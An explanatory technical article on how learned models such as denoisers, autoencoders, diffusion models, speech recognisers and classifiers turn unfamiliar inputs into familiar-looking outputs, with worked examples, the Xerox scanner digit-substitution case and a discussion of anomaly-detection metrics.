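# When learned models turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar outputs

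## What does it mean for a model to replace the unfamiliar with the familiar?

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and its makers can vouch for it only on inputs that resemble those examples. Given a different kind of input, many models still produce an output that looks ordinary. For example, if a model has learned only from photographs of undamaged parts and is given one of a scratched part, the picture it produces may leave out the scratch, with nothing to mark where it was. Photographers rely on the same behaviour to clean up grainy images, but it does harm when it removes a scratch that someone needed to see.

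In 2013, an office scanner that used no machine learning produced a very clear case of this. David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* (2013) describes how Kriesel and colleagues scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre and printed it again. The plan had a box in each room giving its floor area. On the copy, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres, and the plainly much larger room next to it as 14. The wrong digits were sharp and neatly set. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, which somebody spotted only because the figures in such tables usually run in ascending order.

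To save space, the scanner's software cut each page into small image segments, grouped those that matched, and stored one segment from each group to use in place of the others. When the matching was too loose, a 6 was grouped with 8s and came out as a clean 8, with the same small dent on its left side as the stored one. Xerox (2013) conceded in a question-and-answer sheet of 13 August that pattern matching could substitute characters but called this unlikely at factory settings, although Kriesel had already reproduced it at those settings. Kriesel's *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug* reports that the company also told him by telephone that the bug affected every compression mode. The patches listed in Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013) came out between 22 August and 10 October.

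The software in those machines had not learned anything. It matched patterns within one document, and the only familiar shapes it had were that document's own symbols. The case therefore doesn't explain why a neural network would behave this way, but it does illustrate the basic problem. The system replaces an odd mark with a similar, more familiar one, and the result looks as clean as everything around it.

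### The vocabulary

The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of the examples a model learned from. An input is *unfamiliar*, or out-of-distribution (OOD), when it is very unlikely under that distribution or absent from it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but an ordinary one can only pick one of the foods it has names for. The paper distinguishes a new kind of object, like the person in the selfie, from a known object that only looks different, such as a known food in an unusual style of picture. Engineers usually want a model to reject new kinds of objects but still handle known ones shown in a new style.

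An *anomaly* is the part of an input that departs from what is normal for the task. The task must define "normal". For a detector of things that are not hot dogs, a steak is an anomaly even if nothing is wrong with it. Anomalies can therefore be harmless, and an input can be unfamiliar without being faulty, such as a defect-free component with a rare design.

The *data manifold* is a geometric picture of normality, in which researchers imagine natural images as a thin, curved set inside the enormous space of possible pixel grids. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a thought experiment. Filling a grid with random pixel values will practically never produce a natural image, however many times you try, but slightly deforming a real photograph gives you another natural image. Published estimates of the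 number of independent directions in which natural images vary are orders of magnitude smaller than the number of pixels.

*Projection* maps an input to a nearby or plausible point on the manifold. *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (Bauer, 2026) contrasts two meanings of "nearby", the geometrically closest normal image and the normal image that differs from the input in the fewest pixels. For a scratched part, the second is the useful one because it repaints the scratch and leaves the rest unchanged. Bauer's basic requirement is that a model *f* should satisfy *f*(*x*) = *x* exactly when *x* is normal, which learned models do only approximately.

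An *autoencoder* is a neural network whose output has the same form as its input. In the classic design, an encoder compresses the input into a few numbers and a decoder expands them again. Training makes the output match the input as closely as possible. This output is a *reconstruction*, the model's version of its input or, in a medical scanner, of the object being scanned, based on incomplete measurements. The difference between an input and its reconstruction is the *residual*. The Xerox files contained no residuals. Their image format, JBIG2, also has a lossless mode, which stores a small difference image for every reused symbol so that the true character can be restored, but Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left out that step.

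A *denoiser* is a model trained to recover a clean example from a noisy one. It depends on a *prior*, the probabilities the model assigns to possible clean images before it receives an input. The prior shifts the estimate away from the measurement, by an amount that has an exact formula when the noise is Gaussian (Milanfar and Delbracio, 2024, *Denoising*). A *monitor* is a person or program that watches a system and raises an alarm or blocks an action. An *OOD detector* is a monitor that scores how unfamiliar an input is, whatever the main model does with it.

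### Four responses to an unfamiliar input

A model given an unfamiliar input can change it into something familiar, pass it through unchanged, fall back on a default answer, or answer erratically.

An autoencoder can replace one unfamiliar input with a familiar output and return another unchanged. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) considers a toy model in which every normal example lies on a diagonal line, so its two coordinates are equal. Suppose the training examples run from (1, 1) to (10, 10), and the autoencoder must compress each pair into one number. It can store the position along the diagonal and reconstruct every normal pair perfectly. If the input is (4, 6), it returns the normal pair (5, 5), and the residual, the difference between input and output, shows the mismatch. If the input is (1000, 1000), a hundred times larger than anything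 in training, it returns (1000, 1000) and the residual is zero. Bouman and Heskes prove more generally that, for any chosen distance, a linear autoencoder reconstructs without error some input at least that far from all the training data.

An image model can be trained specifically to change its input. Bauer's method pastes foreign textures over parts of defect-free images and trains the network to restore what was underneath. When an image has a real defect, the trained network keeps the normal regions and replaces the defect with a pattern that fits its surroundings.

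Speech recognition models give both default and erratic answers. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's Whisper model on 301,317 recordings without speech, including animal sounds, background noise and silence. The correct transcript for each is blank, but Whisper produced text for 40.3% of them. Two default answers, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", accounted for about 35% of the invented transcripts. The researchers consider Whisper's training on video transcripts a strong factor.

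The rest of the inventions were less orderly. Some 9% involved looping, where the transcript keeps repeating a fragment, and about a third were strings that occurred only once in the collection. The invented text also often changed with the length of the clip. When the researchers cut or extended 200 clips to fixed lengths, fewer than a third of the resulting inventions matched what the original clip had produced. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes inventions of this kind as systematic rather than random, which fits the stock phrases but fits the one-off strings poorly. The same paper cites a much lower rate for Whisper transcriptions in general, with about 1% containing unsupported content and a higher rate for recordings with long pauses.

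Users can easily notice looping text, but only someone who has read a lot of transcripts is likely to recognize a stock phrase as invented. Barański and colleagues built a filter that deletes phrases from a list of typical inventions. Together with the removal of loops, it cut the word error rate on speech padded with other sounds from 104.8% to 17.1%. (Invented words count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%.) But they had to leave "thank you" off the list because people really do say it, even though it made up a quarter of all the inventions.

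If a model reproduces an anomaly intact, a person can still see it in the output, but a program that checks only the residual will miss it. When the model changes the anomaly into something normal, the residual contains it, and a person who sees only the output can't detect the change unless the result clashes with its context, such as a small number in a big room.

### What makes a change silent

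A change is silent when the output looks normal, no warning comes with it, and nobody compares it with the original or keeps the original for later. The Xerox scans met all these conditions. The administrator's settings panel had one warning and the manual of about 300 pages had two more, but none came with the scanned page. Kriesel pointed out that once the paper was gone, nobody could prove which characters had been on it.

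Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) use a narrower definition for classifiers. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, they call a failure silent when a wrong prediction has a high confidence score. They tested nine ways of scoring confidence on four biomedical image tasks, and none reliably prevented silent failures. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled some malignant skin lesions benign. The lesions came from a clinic that had contributed no training data, and they resembled benign lesions because they were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant ones in training. The benchmark averages the error rate over increasingly strict confidence cut-offs. For the simplest confidence score, this average was about 0.5% on familiar skin lesions and 49.3% on lesion types missing from the training data.

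AI agents can also fail silently. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies agents that use software tools to complete customer-service tasks. An agent fails silently when it misses its goal, raises no error and ends with a fluent reply. The researchers could tell these runs from successful ones because their test bed scored each run by the final state of a database, not by the conversation. Someone who has a scanned page but no paper original lacks such an independent record.

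### Why people want this behaviour

Every sensor adds noise. Milanfar and Delbracio describe a measured image as a clean component plus a rough one, and a denoiser estimates the clean component and discards the rest. To remove noise, it has to change unexpected pixels. Someone with a grainy night photograph of a smooth wall wants the grain replaced by what such a wall usually looks like.

A denoiser can remove anomalies along with noise. Milanfar and Delbracio discuss a method that uses a denoiser to split an image into a self-similar background and a residual of distinctive, non-repeating elements. The residual may contain noise, anomalies, or both, so the method needs a separate statistical test to find the anomalies. Discarding the residual without such a test would remove a small real defect along with the noise.

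Factory inspection deliberately uses the same erasure to find defects. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes reconstruction methods as an attempt to "heal" the image. The model restores the image to normal, and comparing the result with the original shows what the model removed. A model that perfectly paints over a crack is a good inspection tool as long as the original photograph is available for comparison. The same model is a hazard if a colleague downstream receives only the healed picture, because the crack is no longer visible.

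### How researchers score a detector

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. At any threshold, it has a *recall* (or true positive rate), the share of anomalies it catches, and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of normal inputs that set it off. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces it.

Suppose a detector ranks ten machine parts from most to least suspicious, and the only two defective parts rank first and third. A threshold just below the third part catches both defects but also flags one of the eight sound parts, a false alarm rate of 12.5%.

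*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, and random ordering gives 0.5 however rare the anomalies are, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains for the similar case of correct and incorrect predictions. The ten parts form 16 pairs of one defective and one sound part. The detector scores the defective part higher in 15 of them, so its AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

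*Average precision* is a weighted mean of precision, the share of alarms that are real. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* defines average precision as AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁)Pₙ, where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the nth threshold. Here precision is 1 when the first defect is found and 2/3 when the second is found. Each defect adds half of the recall, so the average precision is about 0.83.

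Defects become rarer if we replace each sound part with ten copies that have the same score, giving 80 sound parts and still two defective ones. The AUROC stays at 0.94 and the false-alarm rate stays at 12.5%, but the threshold that catches both defects now sets off twelve alarms, ten of them false, and average precision drops to 0.58. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that the precision-based score of random guessing roughly tracks the share of anomalies, which in this example falls from 20% to about 2.4%. An average precision of 0.58 is therefore well above chance in the larger batch, though most of the alarms an inspector checked would still be false.

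*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that average precision is not always the better measure when anomalies are rare. According to its analysis, average precision gives more weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring inputs. This suits a reviewer who has time to check only the first few alarms, but it may not suit others.

Published scores can mislead in other ways. In the 2026 study of metrics, random guessing averaged an AUROC of 0.5, but a single run on very imbalanced data could reach about 0.75 by luck, so a high score based on a handful of anomalies is weak evidence that a detector works. Yang and colleagues describe benchmarks that count *normal* inputs as the positives, so a "false positive" there is an anomaly that the detector missed. An AUROC of 0.5 is also sometimes too low a baseline. Naagarajan and Streif's detector, which measures how far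 an agent's internal activations lie from those of successful runs, reached 0.787. Counting the steps in each run reached 0.716, so about three quarters of the improvement over chance was available without looking inside the model.

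## Why does a denoiser pull an input toward its training data?

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, some more plausibly than others, but a denoiser has to give a single output. Engineers usually train a denoiser by adding random noise to clean examples and penalising the squared difference between the network's output and the original. That penalty explains much of the pull toward familiar examples, whatever network they use.

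### The best guess is an average

Call the noisy input *y* and the unknown clean example *x*. Given *y*, each possible *x* has some probability of being the source, its *posterior* probability. If the denoiser answers *D*, its expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(x − D)² | y] = Var(x | y) + (E[x | y] − D)²

The variance term measures how widely the candidates are spread, and no choice of *D* can reduce it. The other term is zero when *D* equals the candidates' mean. So the best output under squared error is the average of the clean examples that could have produced the input, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

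A candidate's weight depends on how common it is and on how easily noise could have turned it into *y*. Take Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the *noise level*, and a training set x₁, …, x_N in which every example counts equally. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, write the ideal denoiser for this case as

D(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

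where ‖y − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the input and training example *i*. The weights add up to 1, and only training examples have any. The output is therefore a blend of training examples whatever the input was. In geometric terms, as Permenter and Yuan (2023) note in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, it lies in the *convex hull* of the data, the set of all weighted averages of data points. Consider a scratch that is darker than the same spot in every training photograph. No blend of those photographs can contain it, however clearly it shows in the input.

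### Tweedie's formula

The same average has another form, which has become the standard way to think about denoising:

D(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

Here p_σ(y) is the probability density of noisy inputs, or how often you would get something close to *y* if you drew clean examples at random and added noise of level σ. It looks like the data with every point blurred into a Gaussian bump. The gradient ∇ log p_σ(y), called the *score*, points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest, and its length is how steeply it rises. Multiplying the score by σ² turns that slope into a distance, and the denoiser moves the input that far in the score's direction, toward places where noisy inputs are more common.

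The formula follows from the weighted average. At *y*, the slope of the bump around xᵢ is the bump's height times (xᵢ − y)/σ². Adding up these slopes and dividing by the total height p_σ(y) gives the weighted average of (xᵢ − y)/σ², which equals (D(y) − y)/σ². Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula. It is named after M.C.K. Tweedie because the statistician Herbert Robbins credited him with it, but *A New Perspective On Denoising Based On Optimal Transport* (2023) traces it to an earlier paper that credits the astronomer Arthur Eddington.

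A network has to learn the score from examples and will get it slightly wrong. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) shows that an error in the score becomes an error σ² times as large in the estimate. Training keeps that error small where noisy training examples fall but does not directly control it anywhere else.

### A worked example

Let the data be single numbers instead of images, half of them −1 and half +1. Comparing the two bumps at *y* gives odds of exp(2y/σ²) in favour of +1, and the weighted average simplifies to

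D(y) = tanh(y/σ²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1.

When σ = 0.5, an input of *y* = 3 is very unlikely, because noise would have to move the training point +1 by four standard deviations. The denoiser returns tanh(12), which differs from 1 by less than one part in ten billion. Tweedie's formula gives the same answer, since the score at 3 is −8 and multiplying it by σ² = 0.25 gives a step of −2, from 3 to 1.

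An ordinary input of 1.1 also comes out as almost exactly 1, so the output doesn't show how unusual the 3 was. This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. A 3 is very unlikely under +1, but it is about 26 billion times less likely under −1, and there are no other candidates. The density p_σ(3) is tiny, which would show that the input is unusual. But the formula uses only the slope of the log density, which can be ordinary even where the density is very low.

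Now let 1% of the clean examples be 0, with the rest still split evenly between −1 and +1, and suppose the input is *y* = 0. It matches the rare example exactly. The posterior probability of the rare example is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 exp(−1/2σ²))

which is about 97% at σ = 0.25, 7% at σ = 0.5 and 2% at σ = 1. At low noise, a perfect match outweighs the rarity. At high noise the match means little, because −1 and +1 could easily have produced the same input and there are 99 times as many of them.

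If the rare example is a hundred times rarer, at one in 10,000, its chance at σ = 0.25 falls from 97% to 23%. If it never occurs in the training data, its chance is zero at every noise level. Whether the denoiser erases an example depends on how rare it is and how far it is from the common examples, relative to the noise level σ.

In this example, the average is always 0 because −1 and +1 cancel, so the output doesn't show the erasure. Moving all of the common examples to +1 makes it visible. The probabilities stay the same, but an input of 0 now comes out as 0.03 at σ = 0.25 and as 0.93 at σ = 0.5.

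*Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) shows a similar effect on faces. The researchers added very strong noise to portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hats and eyeglasses are uncommon, then applied Tweedie's formula once. The result kept the pose and apparent gender of typical portraits but replaced the distinctive features of unusual ones with common features. These pictures are examples and not a measured rate, but they fit the arithmetic, since the output approaches the average of the whole dataset at the strongest noise.

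### How a diffusion model uses small steps

A *diffusion model* uses a denoiser to generate images, sound, molecules or other data. The denoiser is a single network trained to remove noise at many levels, from barely visible grain to pure static. To generate an image, the program starts with static, uses the denoiser to estimate the clean image, moves the current image part of the way toward that estimate, and repeats at a lower noise level.

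In a widely used version called DDIM, the fraction moved is 1 − σ_new/σ_old, so going from σ = 1 to σ = 0.8 covers a fifth of the distance. With the two-point data and a starting value of 0.3, five steps look like this:

| Noise level | Current value | Denoiser's estimate | Fraction moved | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1/5 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 1/4 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1/3 | 0.46 |
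| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1/2 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 1.00 | all | 1.00 |

The estimates start close to the middle and sharpen as the noise level drops. A starting value of −0.3 would have ended at −1.

Permenter and Yuan interpret these steps as gradient descent on the squared distance to the data manifold, which requires each denoising step to approximate a projection, or a move to the nearest point on the manifold. They argue that this holds at low noise because, when the manifold has far fewer dimensions (*d*) than an image has pixel values (*n*), nearly all of a small random perturbation points away from the manifold, so a projection nearly undoes it. Roughly √(d/n) of the distance remains, or a tenth if there are 3,000 pixel values and 30 dimensions. At very high noise, the whole dataset is so far away that any weighted average of it lies in about the right direction. At noise levels in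 between, an input can be halfway between two examples, where the approximation fails. In 10,000 simulated runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they found that the ideal denoiser's approximation error stayed small throughout.

Their argument holds only if the noise level given to the denoiser matches the input's actual distance from the manifold. An anomaly can break that match. For example, a large stain on an otherwise clean photograph may put it far from every normal image even though the noise level is set low. The ideal denoiser would still return something from its training set, as it did with the 3, but a trained network was not trained on such inputs at that noise level.

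### Averaging over the possibilities, or picking one

A single denoising step returns an average of the possible clean examples, whereas a diffusion model that repeats the step until the noise is gone returns one particular example. DDPM, a type of diffusion model, adds a little fresh noise after each step, so the same noisy input can lead to different results in different runs. With an ideal denoiser and small enough steps, the chance of getting each result equals its posterior probability given the noisy input.

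For the two-point data with σ = 1 and an input of 0.1, the average is about 0.1, a value that no clean example has. A sampler returns +1 in 55% of runs and −1 in the other 45%. In images, an average of very different candidates is blurry, which a viewer can notice, but a sample is sharp and looks like real data even when it is wrong. For the input of 3, averaging and sampling give nearly the same result, because nearly all the probability is on one candidate.

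The rare example shows how misleading an average can be. At σ = 0.5, averaging correctly turned an input of 0 into 0, but mostly because −1 and +1 cancelled out. A sampler would return −1 or +1 in 93% of runs.

Averages also vary less than the data they come from, so denoised inputs bunch together more tightly than the clean examples did. *Distributional Shrinkage I* (2025) calls this over-shrinkage and tries to correct it. Bauer proves that a model trained to repair pasted-over regions has the same tendency, because its ideal output fills each region with the average of every filling that fits the surroundings. Bauer expects little blur in practice, because the training data rarely contain many different fillings for the same surroundings. If blur does appear, running the model repeatedly on its own output can sharpen the image, and Bauer gives conditions under which every pass brings it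 closer to normal images.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, tested which features of a photograph survive when noise is added and a diffusion model removes it. They took 10,000 images from ImageNet, ten from each of its 1,000 classes, added noise up to a chosen point in a 1,000-step schedule, and used the model to denoise them. They then used an image classifier to compare each result with the original at several levels of detail. With little noise, only fine details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. When the added noise reached a point roughly halfway through the schedule, the class suddenly changed as well.

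Past that point, some of the original's details turned up in the new object. One leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and at another noise level it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. These results contradict earlier work suggesting that strong noise preserves only large-scale features. The researchers reproduced the pattern in a mathematical model where each object consists of parts and each part of smaller parts. With ideal denoising, the probability of recovering the object's class drops sharply at a threshold noise level, while the smallest parts fade gradually. A familiar detail in the output is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept the object it belonged to. A small defect is also a fine detail, so noise too weak to change the object's class might still alter the defect. This matters when choosing a noise level for purification.

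### Copying the input or recalling the training data

The explanation so far assumes an ideal denoiser. A real network has to extend what it learned to inputs it never saw, and good performance on the training data does not determine how it will do this.

*Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a very simple task. The networks were trained to return their input unchanged, using a single picture of a handwritten 7. A network could fit this training set perfectly either by copying whatever it receives or by outputting the 7 every time, and every network had enough capacity to copy.

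The rule a network learned depended on its design. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, copied almost any picture when they had up to five layers, with some flaws near the edges. With 20 layers, they returned the 7 for every input. At depths in between, they did neither, and their outputs resembled those of an edge detector. Deep fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, also tended to return the 7.

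A fully connected network with only one layer behaved differently from the others. The researchers proved that it splits each input into a part proportional to the training image and a remainder, then reproduces the proportional part and scrambles the remainder using its random initial weights. An input with nothing in common with the training image therefore comes out as pure noise.

After training on 60,000 handwritten digits, a 20-layer convolutional network copied even pictures that were not digits reasonably well, although the same kind of network had returned the 7 when the 7 was its only training image. Two fully connected networks handled new digits and blends of digits but failed on other pictures. The three networks would have seemed about equally good if tested only on digits.

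Another group found that autoencoders can pull inputs toward stored examples, although a single pass may not show it. An *overparameterised* network has more adjustable numbers than it needs to fit its training data. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) proved that a one-layer autoencoder of this kind projects its input onto combinations of its training examples. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019), Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler trained a deep autoencoder on 500 small ImageNet pictures until its error was almost zero, then repeatedly fed its output back in as the next input.

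Each of the 500 pictures was an *attractor*, meaning that the network returns it unchanged and nearby images converge to it when the network is applied repeatedly. The researchers confirmed this by checking that the network shrinks small differences around each picture, which requires all eigenvalues of its Jacobian, the matrix of its local rates of change, to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. They then ran the network repeatedly on 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no end points other than training pictures. Badly corrupted versions of a training picture sometimes led to a different one with similar content.

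In a related network trained on handwritten digits, one pass over an unseen digit could produce what looked like a faithful copy. Each pass moved the input slightly toward a stored example, which appeared only after the output was repeatedly fed back through the network. A user who checks a single output might therefore miss this pull. The stored example that the network reaches need not be the one closest to the input. In a two-dimensional test with six training points, the inputs that led to each point were not the same as the inputs closest to it.

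It is still unclear how general this is. Some of their other networks had attractors that were not training examples, and their proof covers only a network trained on one example. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) later showed that with several training examples, whether attractors form depends on the overall magnitude of the inputs.

### Why diffusion models produce new images

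*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) describes how a diffusion model that learned the ideal denoiser for its training set would always end at one of its training examples, as the two-point model did in the table. The image generators people use mostly produce pictures that were not in their training data, so the ideal denoiser cannot fully describe how they work.

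Dodson and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A network trained on 1,000 images produced memorised images 92.2% of the time, and one trained on 50,000 images never did.

They also gave the networks noisy versions of unseen photographs, one noise level at a time. At low noise, the ideal denoiser for the 1,000 images turned nearly every photograph into a training image. The network trained on the same images did this for at most about 26% of them, at intermediate noise levels, and almost never at very low noise. Yet those intermediate levels determined whether the final images were memorised. When the researchers used the 50,000-image network for that range and the 1,000-image network for the rest, memorisation fell from 92.2% to zero.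 The reverse swap raised it from zero to 92.2%.

Whether a denoiser copies its training data depends partly on how long it is trained. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) surveys work that identifies two moments in training, one when the samples become good and a later one when copying begins. The time needed to get good samples hardly depends on the size of the training set, while the time until copying begins grows in proportion to it. With enough data, developers stop training long before copying starts. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) think this largely settles why big models don't memorise, and that the open question is what a network learns before copying starts. Mirafzali and Marinescu are more cautious and say that no single explanation yet predicts when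 a given model will memorise.

In experiments on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, Marion and Wu found that more data delayed copying and that larger networks began copying sooner. They also found that standard quality measures, which compare a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones, did not detect when the model went from generating new images to copying training images. Throughout this change, the scores were almost the same against training images as against unseen images.

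There is good evidence that what networks learn instead is not arbitrary. According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), separately trained diffusion models often produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise, even if they learned from non-overlapping parts of a dataset. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) offers one reading, that a trained network can approximate the ideal denoiser for the whole population of images its training set came from. The network would then pull inputs toward what is typical of that population rather than toward particular stored images.

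The network's design still matters, at least when data are scarce. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that different denoiser designs, trained on the same 1,000 CelebA portraits, generated clearly different kinds of images. Some designs work locally, estimating each pixel from a small patch around it. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe a formula for a strictly local denoiser that predicts the output of trained convolutional models with high accuracy. The new images this denoiser generates are mosaics of training-set patches. Such a denoiser should do little to correct familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement, as long as they fit together locally.

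Their survey also covers findings that trained denoisers, at moderate and high noise, act much like the ideal denoiser for a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the training data. The numbers −1 and +1 have mean 0 and variance 1, and for a Gaussian with those values the ideal denoiser multiplies its input by 1/(1 + σ²). At σ = 0.5, it would turn an impossible input of 3 into 2.4 instead of 1, and 1,000 into 800. Along a direction in which the training data hardly vary, with a variance of 0.01, the same denoiser would keep only about 4% of any departure from the mean. It would therefore remove nearly all of an anomaly that changes something the training images have in common, but keep most of one that exaggerates a difference among them.

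## Do ordinary predictors also fall back on familiar answers?

A denoiser takes in a picture and returns a picture, so its pull toward the training data shows up as changes to the picture. Most networks return a label or a number, such as the animal in a photograph or the temperature two days from now. Some researchers think these predictors become confidently wrong far from their training data, while others think they drift toward a single default answer.

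### Confidence that grows with distance

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a different linear function in each. If you start at the training data and keep moving in one direction, you eventually enter a region that extends forever in that direction, and each class's score then changes at a constant rate.

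A classifier converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the gaps between scores. Suppose there are two classes and the gap grows by 0.02 per unit of distance. At a distance of 100 the gap is 2, which gives the leading class a probability of 88%. At 500 the gap is 10 and the probability is 99.995%, although the input looks no more like that class than before. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers almost always become highly confident this way.

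The proof applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and image pixels have a maximum brightness. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence therefore can't become arbitrarily high on images. It can still be much too high, so Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method for images. The method searches near each out-of-distribution example for the input that makes the network most confident, and trains the network to have low confidence there.

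### A default answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported nearly the opposite in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less familiar, their networks' predictions moved toward one constant value, often close to what they call the *optimal constant solution*. This is the best answer a model could give if it had to ignore its input:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

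where the yᵢ are the correct answers in the training data and *L* is the loss, the penalty that training minimises. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, *f** is the share of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. Under squared error it is the average training answer. The third loss in the study, Gaussian negative log-likelihood, trains a network to predict a mean and a spread, and *f** is then the mean and spread of all the training answers.

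The researchers trained convolutional networks and a transformer on eight datasets, including photographs of objects and animals, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. They tested these models on noisy or blurred pictures, sketches, lesions from patients in another country, and reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple model to tell it apart from the training data, where a score of 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect separation. Predictions were closer to the optimal constant when this score was higher, under all three losses.

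The Gaussian models' predicted spread rose on unfamiliar inputs, which counts against the explanation that a network's output approaches the constant merely because all its numbers get smaller. The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker than the rest. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only reviews that the model had misclassified, and classifiers tend to be less sure of their mistakes anyway.

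Kang and colleagues trace the drift to shrinking features. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of familiar inputs mostly lie along them. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so each multiplication shrinks them. After enough layers, the biases determine most of the output. The researchers calculated what their digit and photograph classifiers would output if the features at a late layer were zero, and the result closely matched the optimal constant. They also proved that, in simplified deep ReLU networks, the final output stays large only if the features in each layer lie near a single direction.

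They also found exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to cause errors, moved a digit classifier's predictions away from the constant, although these inputs were less familiar than ordinary digits. Their features were larger than normal at every layer, perhaps because the attack had aligned them with the weights. In a model that estimates age from a face, blurring the photograph led the model to predict the default, but adding specks of impulse noise made the predicted age higher and higher. The researchers suspect that the model treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

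An unfamiliar input can therefore keep a network's features large if it contains something the network learned to detect. The malignant skin lesions that a classifier misclassified in Bungert and colleagues' study may be another example, since they looked like the benign lesions it had been trained on.

### How both can be right

The two findings concern inputs that are far from the training data in different ways. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. An input of ordinary size produces small features if it mostly misses the directions the weights respond to, but the same input produces large features if it is scaled up enough. Hein and colleagues let inputs grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues' proof confines them to a ball of fixed radius, and their experiments mostly use images, whose pixel values have a limited range.

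*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also accepts both results. It describes a network given inputs outside its training data as either extending its last linear piece or giving its default, neither of which follows the rule that generated the data. It attributes the default partly to softmax and to normalisation layers, which rescale features inside a network. But softmax only keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, so confidence can still approach 1. Kang and colleagues saw the same trends with and without normalisation, so the mismatch in direction is the better-supported explanation.

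Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, can also fall back on a constant prediction, but by a different mechanism. They read a table of labelled examples along with a new row, and predict the new row's label by weighting the examples. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that if rows are so unfamiliar that the model weights all the examples about equally, it makes the same prediction for all those rows. On those rows, it is right only as often as that one answer is correct. But the proof assumes equal weighting, and the model might instead put nearly all the weight on a few examples when given an unfamiliar row.

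*Exactness at Inference* considers the default in some respects more dangerous than a runaway prediction, because a plausible middling number arouses less suspicion. How easy the default is to recognize depends on the loss and the data. When a classifier gives ten classes 10% each, its uncertainty is obvious. A model trained with squared error gives only the average answer, with nothing to show that it is a default. And if 99% of the parts in a training set were sound, the default is "99% sound", which looks like a confident judgment about the part being inspected.

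### Choosing a cautious default

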